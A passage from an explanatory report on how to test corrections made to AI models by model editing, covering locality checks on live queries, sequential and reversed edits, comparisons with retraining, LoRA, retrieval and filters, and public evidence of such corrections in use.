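The owner can run both the original and the corrected model on a sample of real queries, show users only the original's answers, and compare each pair. This measures locality directly and needs no list of right answers. Chatbots often choose words partly at random, so the owner should also run the original model twice on the same queries. If the original's two answers differ in meaning on 2% of queries, only a difference rate above 2% between the original and corrected models is evidence of side effects.

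People need to read only the pairs of answers that differ, preferably without knowing which model wrote which answer. At the rates in the film-review experiment, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 373 changed answers. Reading them would show the owner that 203 users had lost a right answer and 170 had gained one. A test of average accuracy could easily miss the net loss of 33, because it is less than twice its standard error (√373 ≈ 19).

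This test takes much less work with gated edits, because the owner can run the detectors on millions of old queries and read only the cases where one fires. After an edit that rewrites weights, the owner has to compare the model's complete answers from before and after the edit.

### Free text, long conversations and many edits

A test should have the model write complete answers under the same instructions and settings users will encounter. The corrected question should appear at the start of some conversations and after many turns in others. It should also appear after a retrieved document that supports the old answer, since such a document almost eliminated AlphaEdit's corrections in the experiments on surface compliance. In a few conversations, the user should dispute the correction, as in the tests of belief depth.

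Asking an edited model each question once may not be enough. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that edits consistently make models more uncertain and that current tests substantially overestimate the reliability of single edits. When a model samples its words, it may sometimes give a wrong answer even if its most probable answer is correct. Asking each question 20 times would show how often this happens.

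Sequential tests should use as many corrections as the owner expects to make before the next retraining. In a small test with a useful design, Yang and colleagues made 100 MEMIT edits in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but its success dropped sharply as they added more, and each new batch tended to work less well than the one before. A single score after the last edit would not show whether earlier edits had stopped working or later ones had failed from the start. Tests on hundreds of thousands of real changes, as in WikiBigEdit, can reveal failures that a few hundred edits do not.

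The owner should also test removing a correction from the middle of a long sequence, because some corrections will turn out to be wrong. The result should match a model that received every correction except that one. Deleting a jet-pack detector passes this test by design if the owner built the other detectors independently. Subtracting an old weight-rewriting edit may leave traces, because the editor calculated later updates from weights that included it. Gu and colleagues report that repeated edits leave residues in a model's internal representations and permanently make its memory harder to restore.

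### What to compare the correction with

An editor may beat other editors and still be a poor choice. The owner should give the same errors, and where possible the same budget, to four alternatives:

- Retraining shows how much accuracy the owner gives up by making a quick correction.
- Low-rank fine-tuning, such as LoRA, needs no specialised editor. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2026) tested editors on models that write code with outdated programming interfaces. A variant called AdaLoRA was best at producing the current ones but affected knowledge it should have left alone. Restricting its changes to layers specific to each interface greatly reduced that problem.
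- Retrieval beat weight editing on WikiBigEdit. Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and Liu and colleagues do not count it as genuine model editing. An owner who wants correct answers has no reason to exclude it on that ground.
- An outside filter can block a suspect answer or refer it to a person. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees*, derive upper and lower bounds on the error rate of a system with such a filter. The comparison should include the right answers that the filter blocks.

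Each comparison should report delay, memory and staff time as well as accuracy. The owner should set the acceptable limits before seeing the results, because failures are easy to excuse afterwards. The limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does, but the following results would count against any method that claims to make general, lasting corrections.

| Test | Result that counts against the method |
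|---|---|
| Errors from real use | The old error returns when the owner replays the original conversation |
| Held-out errors of the same kind | The method corrects no more of them than a lookup table does |
| Near misses | New errors do more harm than the corrected ones did |
| Live traffic | The 95% upper limit on harmful changes exceeds the owner's limit |
| Free generation | Corrected facts come out right much less often than facts the model already knew |
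| Many edits in sequence | Earlier corrections or unrelated answers keep getting worse |
| Removal | Answers still differ from those of a model that never had the edit |
| Alternatives | A simpler method does at least as well at the same cost |

### Are such corrections in service anywhere?

The best public evidence of practical use concerns added hyperplanes in video analysis. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2019) describe removing false detections from an industrial video surveillance system, in the airport face-detection case study discussed earlier. REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, also includes an impact case study titled *Novel Concentration of Measure theorems enabling high-accuracy technologies for smart video analytics*. The case study lists two government grants, worth £179,135 and £206,176. According to the University of Leicester, where Gorban and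 Tyukin worked, the grants funded partnerships with ARM/Apical and with Visual Management Systems Limited. Companies therefore helped to develop the technology, but the grants do not show whether a corrector is running in a product today or how well it performs.

A web search in December 2026 found no developer that publicly reports using gated or weight-rewriting edits on language models in a service. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because companies rarely describe how they fix individual errors. Microsoft argued in a 2023 research post that language models and the applications built on them need targeted, cost-effective fixes, but the post did not report using such fixes in a service. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training.
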